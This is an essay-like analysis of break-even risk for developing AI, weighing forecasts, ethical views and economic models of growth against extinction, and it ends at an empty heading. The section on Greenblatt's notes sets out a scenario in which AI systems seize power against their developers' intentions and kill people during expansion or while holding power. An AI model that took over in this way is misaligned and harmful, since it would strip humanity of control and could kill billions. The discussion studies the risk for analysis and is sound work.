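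In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Heads of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd, a writer on AI who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure by July.

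Whether this means superforecasters are underestimating the danger too depends on why their p is low. Suppose one of them puts extinction at 0.4% because she sees a 10% chance that sufficiently powerful AI will arrive this century and a 4% chance that it would then kill everyone. If recent progress convinces her that it will certainly arrive, her p rises tenfold, to 4%. If her 0.4% came instead from an 80% chance of arrival and a 0.5% chance of extinction afterwards, the same change of mind would raise it only to 0.5%. Faster progress could also raise the chance of extinction once it arrives, because it leaves less time to make AI safe, but she can't work out by how much from a mathematics score.

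The superforecasters' caution sometimes made their forecasts more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. A more telling test on AI is due in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%.

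People with high estimates of risk have also made forecasts that can be checked. The research group Epoch AI analyzed predictions for 2025 from 421 volunteers, three-quarters of whom saw a greater than 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Their median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which it did. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. This record is decent, with errors in both directions, and makes their view of AI progress hard to dismiss as hype, but it doesn't show whether their estimates of catastrophic risk are right.

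AI systems cannot settle the matter yet either. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of question. As with human forecasters, a strong record of predicting elections does not show that an AI system's estimates of catastrophic risk are reliable.

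### Declining to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the use of forecasts in public policy, but not to their use by companies or other private decision makers. Individuals can believe what they like, they argue, but a government owes people reasons they could accept for restricting what they may build. They don't think an unexplained probability is such a reason. They want policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. One commenter on the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high, and how the two could say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction if nobody can estimate that risk.

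A decision can still depend on a probability that the person making it declines to state. If Marta says that p is unknowable but still calls AI good, her verdict makes sense only if p is below her break-even of 4.8%, unless she judges by a rule that doesn't use probabilities. Carlsmith similarly writes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no forecast. Marta's verdict implies only an upper limit on p, so she needn't have any view on whether it is 4% or 0.0004%.

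A probability described in words still rests on an estimate, but readers may not be able to tell what it is. Friedman, a scholar of government, cites the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. America's military chiefs privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

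*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) adds that stated probabilities let others track who predicts AI progress well. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends using probabilities alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. The argument about tracking is a good one for forecasts of next year's AI systems, but it is weaker for forecasts of extinction because those never get scored.

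People can also misunderstand each other when they state risks as numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times smaller before using that word. But Ruth, for whom the loss is only four times the gain, would call AI good at 15% and see nothing odd in Khan's description of herself.

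### Living with a range of 1% to 25%

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction within a few decades with its experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Suppose the evidence allows any probability from 1% to 25%. For each probability in that range, the break-even formula can be rearranged to give the largest ratio of loss to gain at which AI still counts as good.

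| p | AI is good if the loss is less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 25% | 3 times the gain |

Someone who thinks the loss is less than three times the gain can call AI good wherever p lies in the range, and someone who thinks it is more than 99 times the gain, like Owen, who puts it at 1,000 times, can likewise call AI bad. For anyone in between, the verdict depends on p. Evidence that p is at least 5% would settle the question for Marta and Joel, and evidence that p is at most 10% would settle it for Ruth, whose break-even is 20%.

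A person who can't narrow the range can still judge whether AI is good by averaging the estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right, because expected value depends only on the average p. If Marta thinks 1% and 25% are equally likely to be right, her p is 13%, and at that probability AI is bad for anyone who thinks the loss is more than 6.7 times the gain. The 25% estimate contributes 12.5 of those 13 percentage points. Marta thinks the loss is 20 times the gain, so to still call AI good she has to be more than 84% confident that the right number is 1% rather than 25%.

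## How bad the catastrophe would be

When Joel decided that a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as success would be good, he used one number for very different outcomes. His 10% chance of catastrophe covers a plague that kills half of humanity, a world where everyone is alive but AI systems make every important decision, and human extinction. Someone else could also put p at 10% but reach the opposite verdict because she is thinking mostly of the plague, while Joel is thinking of extinction.

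Humanity could recover from the plague. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *High Risk, Low Reward* that even after a war that killed 99% of people, civilization "could, and likely would, be rebuilt". Much of the probability that many people give to an AI catastrophe may be for catastrophes with survivors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the AI experts' median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period was four times their median for extinction.

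The harm from permanently losing control of AI is harder to estimate because it might kill everyone or no one. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and joined its board in September 2026, predicts the loss of control more firmly than the deaths. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his prediction for superintelligence built without better alignment: "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." If that happens, he adds, "most people could die".

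### From takeover to extinction

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate how many people an AI takeover would kill. By takeover he means that AI systems seize effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions, and not through deals that they largely honor. If that happens, he guesses, about 50% of people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

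Greenblatt reasons that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion, for instance by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for materials. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive might be enough to save them. The AI might pick up that preference in training, or it might expect someone else, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing humans. He puts the chance of at least a faint motive at about 85%, and the chance that a faint motive would fail at about 20%, perhaps because several AIs are racing each other and none can risk the delay. That leaves a chance of roughly 70% that a faint motive exists and keeps people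 alive.

He then adjusts for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and adds two other ways for people to die.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| AI that wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 4% |
| The takeover itself, including steps to hold on to power | 5% |

These add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the overall expected death toll is about half of humanity.

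Suppose someone puts the probability of takeover at 20%. On Greenblatt's figures, the probability of extinction is then 5%, the probability of a takeover with survivors is 15%, and the expected share of living people who die is 10%. She could honestly give 20%, 10% or 5% as "the risk from AI". If she thinks the loss from a catastrophe would be nine times the gain from avoiding one, her break-even probability of catastrophe is 10%. She should then call AI good if only extinction counts as a loss that large, because its probability is 5%. If every takeover counts, the probability is 20% and she should call AI bad.

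One reader accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10% to 15%. He gave only about a 1% chance that training would produce such a preference, because an alignment effort good enough to produce real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. He thought aliens would give an AI a reason to spare people only if they cared about humans in particular and would not accept a trillion other happy beings in their place. If, as Greenblatt assumes, an AI with no motive to spare people would kill them all, the reader's figure makes extinction at least 85% likely after a takeover. A 20% chance of takeover then means a 17% chance of extinction instead of 5%, and the whole difference comes from guesses about the motives of systems that nobody has built.

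Greenblatt doesn't think disagreements of this size should change what most people do, because humanity would lose most of its future in either case. That is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about the distant future, but if you care mainly about the eight billion people now alive, it matters a great deal whether half of them or nearly all of them die.

### Does disempowerment count?

Attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, whose median estimate was 25%, understood permanent disempowerment in very different ways in their written comments. One thought that disempowerment "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another would count an outcome as disempowerment only if few or none of humanity's values survived. A third wouldn't use the word if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. A fourth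 found the idea hard to define, and asked how much control most people have over how they spend their time even today.

That last question has some force, since hardly anyone alive has ever controlled the course of the world. But people can still remove a government or abandon a bad policy, and nobody could do either after a permanent loss of control. One attendee thought that handing over control would probably go badly whatever alignment method was used, and that anyone who expects disempowerment should therefore think extinction quite likely too.

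This disagreement alone can determine whether AI is judged good for society. One example again uses a 20% chance of takeover, made up of a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance of survival under AI control. The gain is set at 1 and the loss from extinction at 10.

| Life under permanent AI control is... | Expected value | Verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|
| no worse than the baseline | +0.30 | Good |
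| twice as bad as success would be good | 0 | Neutral |
| as bad as extinction | −1.20 | Bad |

Three people could hold these three views while agreeing on every probability and on how terrible extinction would be.

### Counting the people now alive

If humanity went extinct, the people now alive would lose the rest of their lives, about 40 years each. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calls this a large disaster, but one "in the same big ballpark as other ongoing human tragedies" such as poverty, hunger and disease.

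On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an outcome can be good or bad only if it is good or bad for someone. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) attributes a version of this view to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that happiness is good because it is good for people. On this view, making people happy is good, but creating more people who would be happy is morally neutral. Human extinction would therefore not deprive those who would have been born later of anything, because they would never exist.

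On this view, a high risk can be acceptable. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom gave a break-even risk of catastrophe of 33% if success would add 20 years of life and catastrophe would take away 40. His quality-adjusted formula would raise this to 67% if life after success were also twice as good.

Bostrom told readers of that paper that he wouldn't argue for the person-affecting stance as the correct one, and that it might be one component of a more complex view. One objection was that ordinary people also care about their children and about the world going on without them. Those concerns count even if the calculation includes only people alive now. If losing everything they hoped to leave behind is as bad for them as losing another 40 years of life, the loss doubles to 80 years and the break-even risk falls from 33% to 20%. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as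 mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent". At 58, he is among the people whose lives the rush is supposed to lengthen, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk. It also finds that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, presumably because such actors would use the extra safety as a reason to go ahead with deployment.

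### Counting everyone who could come after

Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He believes most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is "very much greater". The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so the last 1% of deaths could prevent almost all of human history from happening.

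Parfit describes two groups who would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that would never exist. Others care little about the sum of happiness but think that the highest achievements in science, art and the pursuit of justice lie in future centuries. The second group's reason is important because Parfit resisted simply adding up lives. Doing so implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent ones. He named this implication the Repugnant Conclusion.

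Bostrom's 2003 paper counts potential lives, including those in space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, holds about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom still puts reducing extinction risk ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of ten million years would waste only about 1% of the time available, or less. For a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

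A break-even calculation needs to count only future life on Earth. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a scenario from the philosopher William MacAskill in which ten billion people at a time live on Earth for another 500 million years, a total of 5 billion billion years of life. Giving 20 more years to each of the eight billion people now alive would add 160 billion years.

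| Who counts, and what success brings | Break-even |
|---|---|
| Living people only; 20 more years each | 33% |
| All generations; 20 more years for the living, nothing for later people | 1 in 31 million |
| All generations; every future life becomes 1% better | 1% |
| All generations; the chance of the long future rises from 80% to 90% | 11% |

The figure of 1 in 31 million comes from counting future generations when AI fails and ignoring them when it succeeds. AI might do nothing for them if later people would have made the same discoveries anyway. But anyone who thinks AI could prevent a nuclear war or an engineered plague has to include the benefit to future generations, which can be enormous, as the loss is. The break-even can then reach Joel's 10% or more.

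### Thorstad's smaller future

Thorstad thinks that such estimates of the future are far too large. One reason is that surviving AI wouldn't make humanity safe from everything else. In *High risk, low reward*, the paper behind his blog post, he starts with a simple model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. Adding up the centuries, each multiplied by the chance of reaching its end, gives an expected future worth

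v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999 centuries. At 20%, which is close to the risk many people who worry about extinction assign to this century, it is worth four. He compares two patients who each have a 20% chance of dying per day. One is in danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense to put great effort into surviving. The other is in danger all year, will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

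Thorstad's other reason is that people are having fewer children. Estimates like MacAskill's assume that the population will stay near the number the Earth can support, but women worldwide now have about 2.3 children each, down from more than five in 1965. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the rate settles at 1.66 children per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a disaster.

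Both corrections greatly change the break-even. In the table, each living person still gains 20 more years, and future people are assumed to live to 100.

| The future if AI causes no catastrophe | Expected years of life at stake | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people, no further risk | 5 billion billion | 1 in 31 million |
| Ten billion people, 0.1% risk per century | 1,000 trillion | 0.016% |
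| Ten billion people, 1% risk per century | 99 trillion | 0.16% |
| Ten billion people, 20% risk per century | 4 trillion | 3.8% |
| Falling births, no further risk | 2.3 to 3.3 trillion | 5% to 6% |

Joel's made-up loss of 20 times the gain fits the bottom two rows quite well. Owen's figure of a thousand would fit a risk of about 0.6% per century. Joel and Owen could both be counting future generations and disagree only about how long humanity is likely to last.

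The main reply to the argument from continuing risk is that the danger may be temporary. *High risk, low reward* calculates that if the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad doubts that the period will be short, because later technologies will probably be more destructive than today's and he finds that the hope of humanity growing wiser lacks detail. Safety research can also backfire, since people who learn to deflect asteroids could steer them toward the Earth.

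But he leaves out the most important reply here, that AI itself might end the danger. In a footnote, he says only that the questions it raises are too difficult to cover in a paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, argues that humanity may face the danger from superintelligence only once, rather than every century, and that a benign superintelligence might neutralize the other threats. The critique gives a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author admitted that the figure was a subjective judgement.

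Even a rough figure undoes most of Thorstad's correction. With a 5% chance of the full 500 million years, the break-even falls from 3.8% to about 1 in 1.6 million, and with a 0.5% chance it is still only 1 in 160,000. This assumes that such small chances should get their full weight, but some decision rules give them less.

It also assumes that humanity has the same chance of lasting safety without AI. If only AI could provide that safety, refusing AI would mean giving up nearly all of the expected future, and the break-even would be above 99.99%. If AI raised the chance from 5% to 6%, the break-even would be 17%. So the critique puts the enormous future back into the calculation without showing whether it counts for or against AI. That depends on how much AI would raise humanity's chance of lasting safety, and I know of no measurement that could settle this.

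The population forecast is open to a similar reply. Thorstad argues that neither high-fertility groups nor new technology is likely to reverse the decline, but he asks readers to remain uncertain about projections over such long periods. Even a small chance of a lasting reversal would dominate the average. The forecast also assumes that people will keep aging and dying as they do now, which advanced AI might change.

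If the forecast is right, it also changes how bad a recoverable catastrophe would be, because a population that doesn't grow back to some ceiling never replaces the descendants that people killed in a war or famine would have had. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden suggesting that such catastrophes could reduce the number of future lives by something like a tenth to a hundredth as much as extinction would. Parfit had a much larger gap between the two in mind.

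### If AI systems outlived humanity

Some people think that human extinction needn't be the end of everything valuable, because AI systems could build a civilization of their own. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk is compatible with this view. It covers outcomes that destroy "Earth-originating intelligent life" or drastically curtail its potential, and AI systems would be intelligent life that originated on Earth. His largest estimates also include simulated people, who raise the loss from each second of delay in colonizing space from more than ten trillion lives to about 100,000 trillion trillion. Anyone who uses the larger number to show how terrible extinction would be accepts that digital lives can count.

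Parfit's second group might also find some comfort here, since AI systems could presumably continue science and art. Thorstad adds that digital populations with a built-in wish to expand might fill the available space, which humans probably won't do. People who value large numbers of digital minds may therefore want to protect those minds even if doing so harms future humans. Thorstad leaves readers to judge that conclusion.

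Nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences. If they didn't, they could fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes without anything going well or badly for anyone. Even conscious successors might lead lives of little worth, so a future with many minds isn't necessarily a good one. The reader who disputed Greenblatt's estimates imagined an AI that picks up a distorted version of concern for people and fills its world with crude simulated humans who constantly praise its work.

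How the successors come to power also matters. People who hand over control deliberately can try to choose successors who share their values. AI systems that take over would be ones that rejected their developers' intentions, so there is little reason to expect them to share those values. Carlsmith gives the last step of his argument a probability of 95%, which leaves at most a 5% chance that a takeover turns out well.

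A deeper objection is that people aren't replaceable. Parfit quotes a writer who compared sentient beings to boilers, to be chosen for how efficiently they turn resources into happiness. Parfit says one could call this a grotesque distortion of morality. On a person-affecting view, a flourishing AI civilization would do nothing to make up for the deaths of the eight billion people it replaced.

Even for someone who accepts replacement, the successors would have to be very good to change the verdict under the largest estimates. If their civilization were worth half as much as humanity's 500 million years, the break-even would move only from 1 in 31 million to about 1 in 16 million. To reduce the loss to Joel's 20 times the gain, their civilization would have to match the value of the human future to within one part in 1.6 million. In Thorstad's smaller future, with a 20% risk every century,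 successors worth half as much would raise the break-even from 3.8% to about 7%, which would change the verdict of someone whose p is 5%.

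## What economic models say about trading growth against extinction

Joel made up his figure of 20 for how many times as bad a catastrophe would be as success would be good. Economists can base a similar figure on what societies already pay to prevent deaths. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) compares this with average consumption of about $40,000 a year and finds that a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. Jones uses that ratio to work out how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth.

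Governments normally apply the $10 million figure to small risks, such as those from a dangerous road. It may not be valid for a large risk that everyone dies at once, but all of Jones's results depend on it.

### Tenfold riches or extinction

In a one-step version of the problem, AI immediately either multiplies everyone's consumption by ten or kills everyone. Call today's consumption 1, and let u(c) be the value of a year of life at consumption c, with death at zero. Launching AI is worthwhile if (1 − p)u(10) is greater than u(1), so the highest acceptable risk is

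1 − u(1)/u(10)

This is the break-even probability again. The gain is u(10) − u(1), and the loss is u(1), which is everything people have now.

A year of life today is worth 6. Its value at ten times today's consumption depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists call the curvature of utility. With a curvature of 1, known as log utility, doubling people's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. With a curvature of 2, the value falls to a quarter, and with 3, to an eighth.

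| Curvature | Value of a year of life, u(c) | At ten times today's consumption | Acceptable risk | Acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 8.30 | 28% | Anything below 100% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/c | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2c²) | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

Even unlimited consumption hardly changes the figures for curvatures of 2 and 3, because the value of a year of life has a ceiling. With a curvature of 2 the ceiling is 7, and a tenfold increase in consumption already raises the value from 6 to 6.9, so further growth could add at most 0.1. Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough increase in consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that economists mostly use curvatures above 1.

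This ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. If success also doubled everyone's remaining years, it would be worth 2 × 6.9 = 13.8 with a curvature of 2, and the acceptable risk would rise from 13% to 57%. With a curvature of 3, it would rise from 7.6% to 54%. Doubling lifespans without making anyone richer would justify a risk of 50%. Curvature no longer matters much because the gain from medicine and the loss from extinction are both measured in years of life.

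### How long to run AI

In Jones's first model, society chooses how many years to run AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a fixed chance of ending the world. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, people enjoy the higher consumption forever. Population size and the weight given to the future affect the benefit of growth and the loss from extinction equally, so they cancel out.

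Suppose AI brings a growth rate of g and a yearly extinction risk of δ. Measured in years of consumption, society gains g from running AI for one more year and loses δ times the value of a year of life. It should therefore continue until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that threshold is 10 years. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at the start, and its value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from another dollar.

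| Curvature | Stop when consumption reaches | Years of running AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. But the gamble is only slightly better than leaving AI switched off, because a 67% chance of a year worth 10 has an expected value of 6.7, compared with 6 today.

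If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, below the starting value of 6, and society should never switch AI on at any of the three curvatures. The threshold is a risk of 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up both the 1% and the 2%, and nobody could measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI, so the results are easier to compare with Joel's p. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. He calculates the highest acceptable risk with mortality unchanged and with mortality halved, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

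| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a curvature of 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of 7.1% in this version, about half the 14% in the one-step version. The figure is lower because people who refuse AI still get 2% richer each year, rather than staying at today's consumption forever, so AI adds less.

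Longer lives also raise the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and deaths bring the total to 2%. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the same kind of life worth a third more and justifies a 25% risk even if nobody gets richer. With a curvature of 2 or 3, an economic boom raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points more, so whether AI will reduce deaths matters more than how much growth it is forecast to bring.

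Giving more weight to the future strengthens both results. With a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. The 91% depends heavily on Jones's assumption of a fixed birth rate, under which fewer deaths mean faster population growth forever. He also gives a more robust example, with a constant number of births and no discounting, in which doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

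### Why another model allows almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and reach much more cautious answers. Their break-even risks are 45%, 0.28% and 0.001% for curvatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. They assume that consumption grows by 30% a year if AI takes over the important decisions and by 1.75% if it doesn't, and they discount the future by 3% a year. With a curvature of 2, Jones's limit of 4.9% is about 4,000 times theirs, even though their AI brings three times as much growth as his, which one would expect to make them accept more risk.

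Most of the gap comes from the value they place on being alive. Jones sets it to match the $10 million. Growiec and Prettner instead give life a value of zero at the lowest consumption a person can survive on, and express today's consumption as a multiple of that minimum. Their results imply a multiple of about 47,000, as if an American could live on roughly a dollar a year. The table shows the resulting value of a year of life, and how their limits change if a year of life is worth six years' consumption and everything else stays the same.

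| Curvature | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Their acceptable risk | Acceptable risk if the value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth 430 years' consumption, let alone 47,000. Someone who did would give up nearly everything they own to avoid a tiny risk. Growiec and Prettner treat a curvature of 1.5 as the realistic case, but their 0.28% figure is a poor guide to how much risk people should accept, and the 16% figure is more believable.

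Growiec and Prettner's paper is more useful on the timing of a catastrophe. In Jones's models, people learn at once whether they have survived. Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that starts with good goals, can't be corrected, and causes extinction decades later. In their realistic case, AI that is certain to cause extinction is worth having only if the extinction comes at least 196 years after AI takes over. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the minimum falls to 63 years. They also consider a risk that keeps rising as consumption grows, and in their realistic case such AI is never worth having.

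They also assume that very fast growth requires AI to take over, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. The choice is then between very fast growth with AI in charge and growth of 1.75% a year with people in control. If people could stay in control and still have growth of 10%, the gain from a takeover would be much smaller. With a curvature of 1.5 and a year of life worth six years' consumption, the acceptable risk would fall from 16% to about 5%.

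### Paying to lower the risk

Someone who thinks AI is worth the risk should still want to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how much the spending actually lowers the risk. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if he gives no weight to future generations.

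*Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investor's newsletter, reports some of the higher results: 8.3% of GDP a year when the risk over ten years is half as large as first assumed, and 29.5% when people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison suggests that large spending is politically possible, but it also casts doubt on valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 0.3% risk was worth $30,000 a person, or more than 30% of GDP, so the country paid less than an eighth of that amount. At the rate it did pay, a 1% risk from AI spread over 20 years would justify spending about 0.7% of GDP a year instead of 5%.

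Growiec and Prettner's figures are much higher. With log utility, they find that people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is easier to understand because the economy would be growing by 30% a year, which would return consumption to today's level in about seven years. Living on an eighth of today's consumption in the first year would still be miserable, and a government that proposed it would presumably lose power.

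Jones's figure of at least 1% of GDP leaves out future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should use the same kind of reasoning to set policy on catastrophes, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing them. They don't think democratic governments can set policy using an argument based on the distant future, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

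### When waiting pays

Jones leaves delay out of *The A.I. Dilemma*, but notes that it may be best to hold off using AI while the risk can still be lowered. Suppose that waiting cuts the probability of catastrophe from p to p′ and reduces the gain from success by D. Launching now is worth (1 − p)G − pL, and launching later is worth (1 − p′)(G − D) − p′L. Subtracting the first from the second shows that delay pays when

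(p − p′)(G + L) > (1 − p′)D

The left side is the reduction in risk multiplied by the difference between success and catastrophe. The right side is the loss from waiting, which people bear only if the launch succeeds. If waiting doesn't reduce the risk, the left side is zero and there is no reason to wait. Passing this test doesn't make AI good, because launching in ten years can be better than launching today and still be worse than never launching.

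In the one-step example with tenfold consumption and a curvature of 2, the gain is 0.9 and the loss is 6. Cutting the risk from 10% to 5% is then worth a delay that loses up to 40% of the gain. The limit is 19% with log utility and 69% with a curvature of 3. If people have 40 years left and each year of waiting loses a fortieth of the gain, the longest worthwhile delay is 8 years with log utility, 16 years with a curvature of 2 and 28 years with a curvature of 3. People should therefore be willing to wait longer when extra consumption loses its value more quickly.

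Houlden (2024) extended the framework of Jones's *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. According to a correction in August 2025, the original code had searched for the best pause only near its starting point. In the corrected results, pausing was the best choice in some cases where the original code had missed it.

### Bostrom's timetable

In Bostrom's 2026 paper, the main cost of delay is that people die while they wait. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5% of people now alive die each year. A successful launch of superintelligence would reduce that to 0.07%. Meanwhile, safety research reduces the risk of a disastrous launch by a constant percentage every year. To give living people as many expected years as possible, humanity should keep waiting as long as

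yearly fall in the risk > 2.5% × (chance that a launch now would succeed) − 0.07%

If the risk starts at 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year, it initially falls at a rate of 2.1 percentage points a year. The right side is 2.5% × 80% − 0.07%, or 1.9%, so waiting is barely worthwhile. After eight months the risk has dropped to 19%, and further waiting would lose more years than it saved. The same calculation gives a stopping point for any rate of progress.

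| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

With Joel's 10% risk, humanity should launch at once under the model if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and wait about 19 months if research halves it each year. The top row looks alarming because it involves launching at a 69% risk of killing everyone. Safety improves by only 1% a year in that case, so people alive today would die of other causes while waiting for a small reduction in risk.

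These results depend on giving full weight to years of life that are centuries away. When Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year and assumes that life after the launch is no better than before, the best choice for a risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year is to wait 29 years instead of launching immediately. If he assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

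Bostrom also allows for the possibility that a tenth extra century may be worth less to people than the first. But he uses a curvature of only 0.26 for years of life, a typical value from health economics, while Jones uses 2 or 3 for consumption. In Bostrom's simplest case, this lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%. Health economists estimated the 0.26 from attitudes to ordinary lifespans, so it is weak evidence of what somebody would give for 1,400 years.

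Bostrom often finds it best to develop advanced AI sooner and then pause before deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects the most useful safety research to happen during the pause, when researchers can study the actual system they are worried about. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months of the pause, 25% a year for the following year and 5% a year after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%.

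### Objections from people who would be on the operating table

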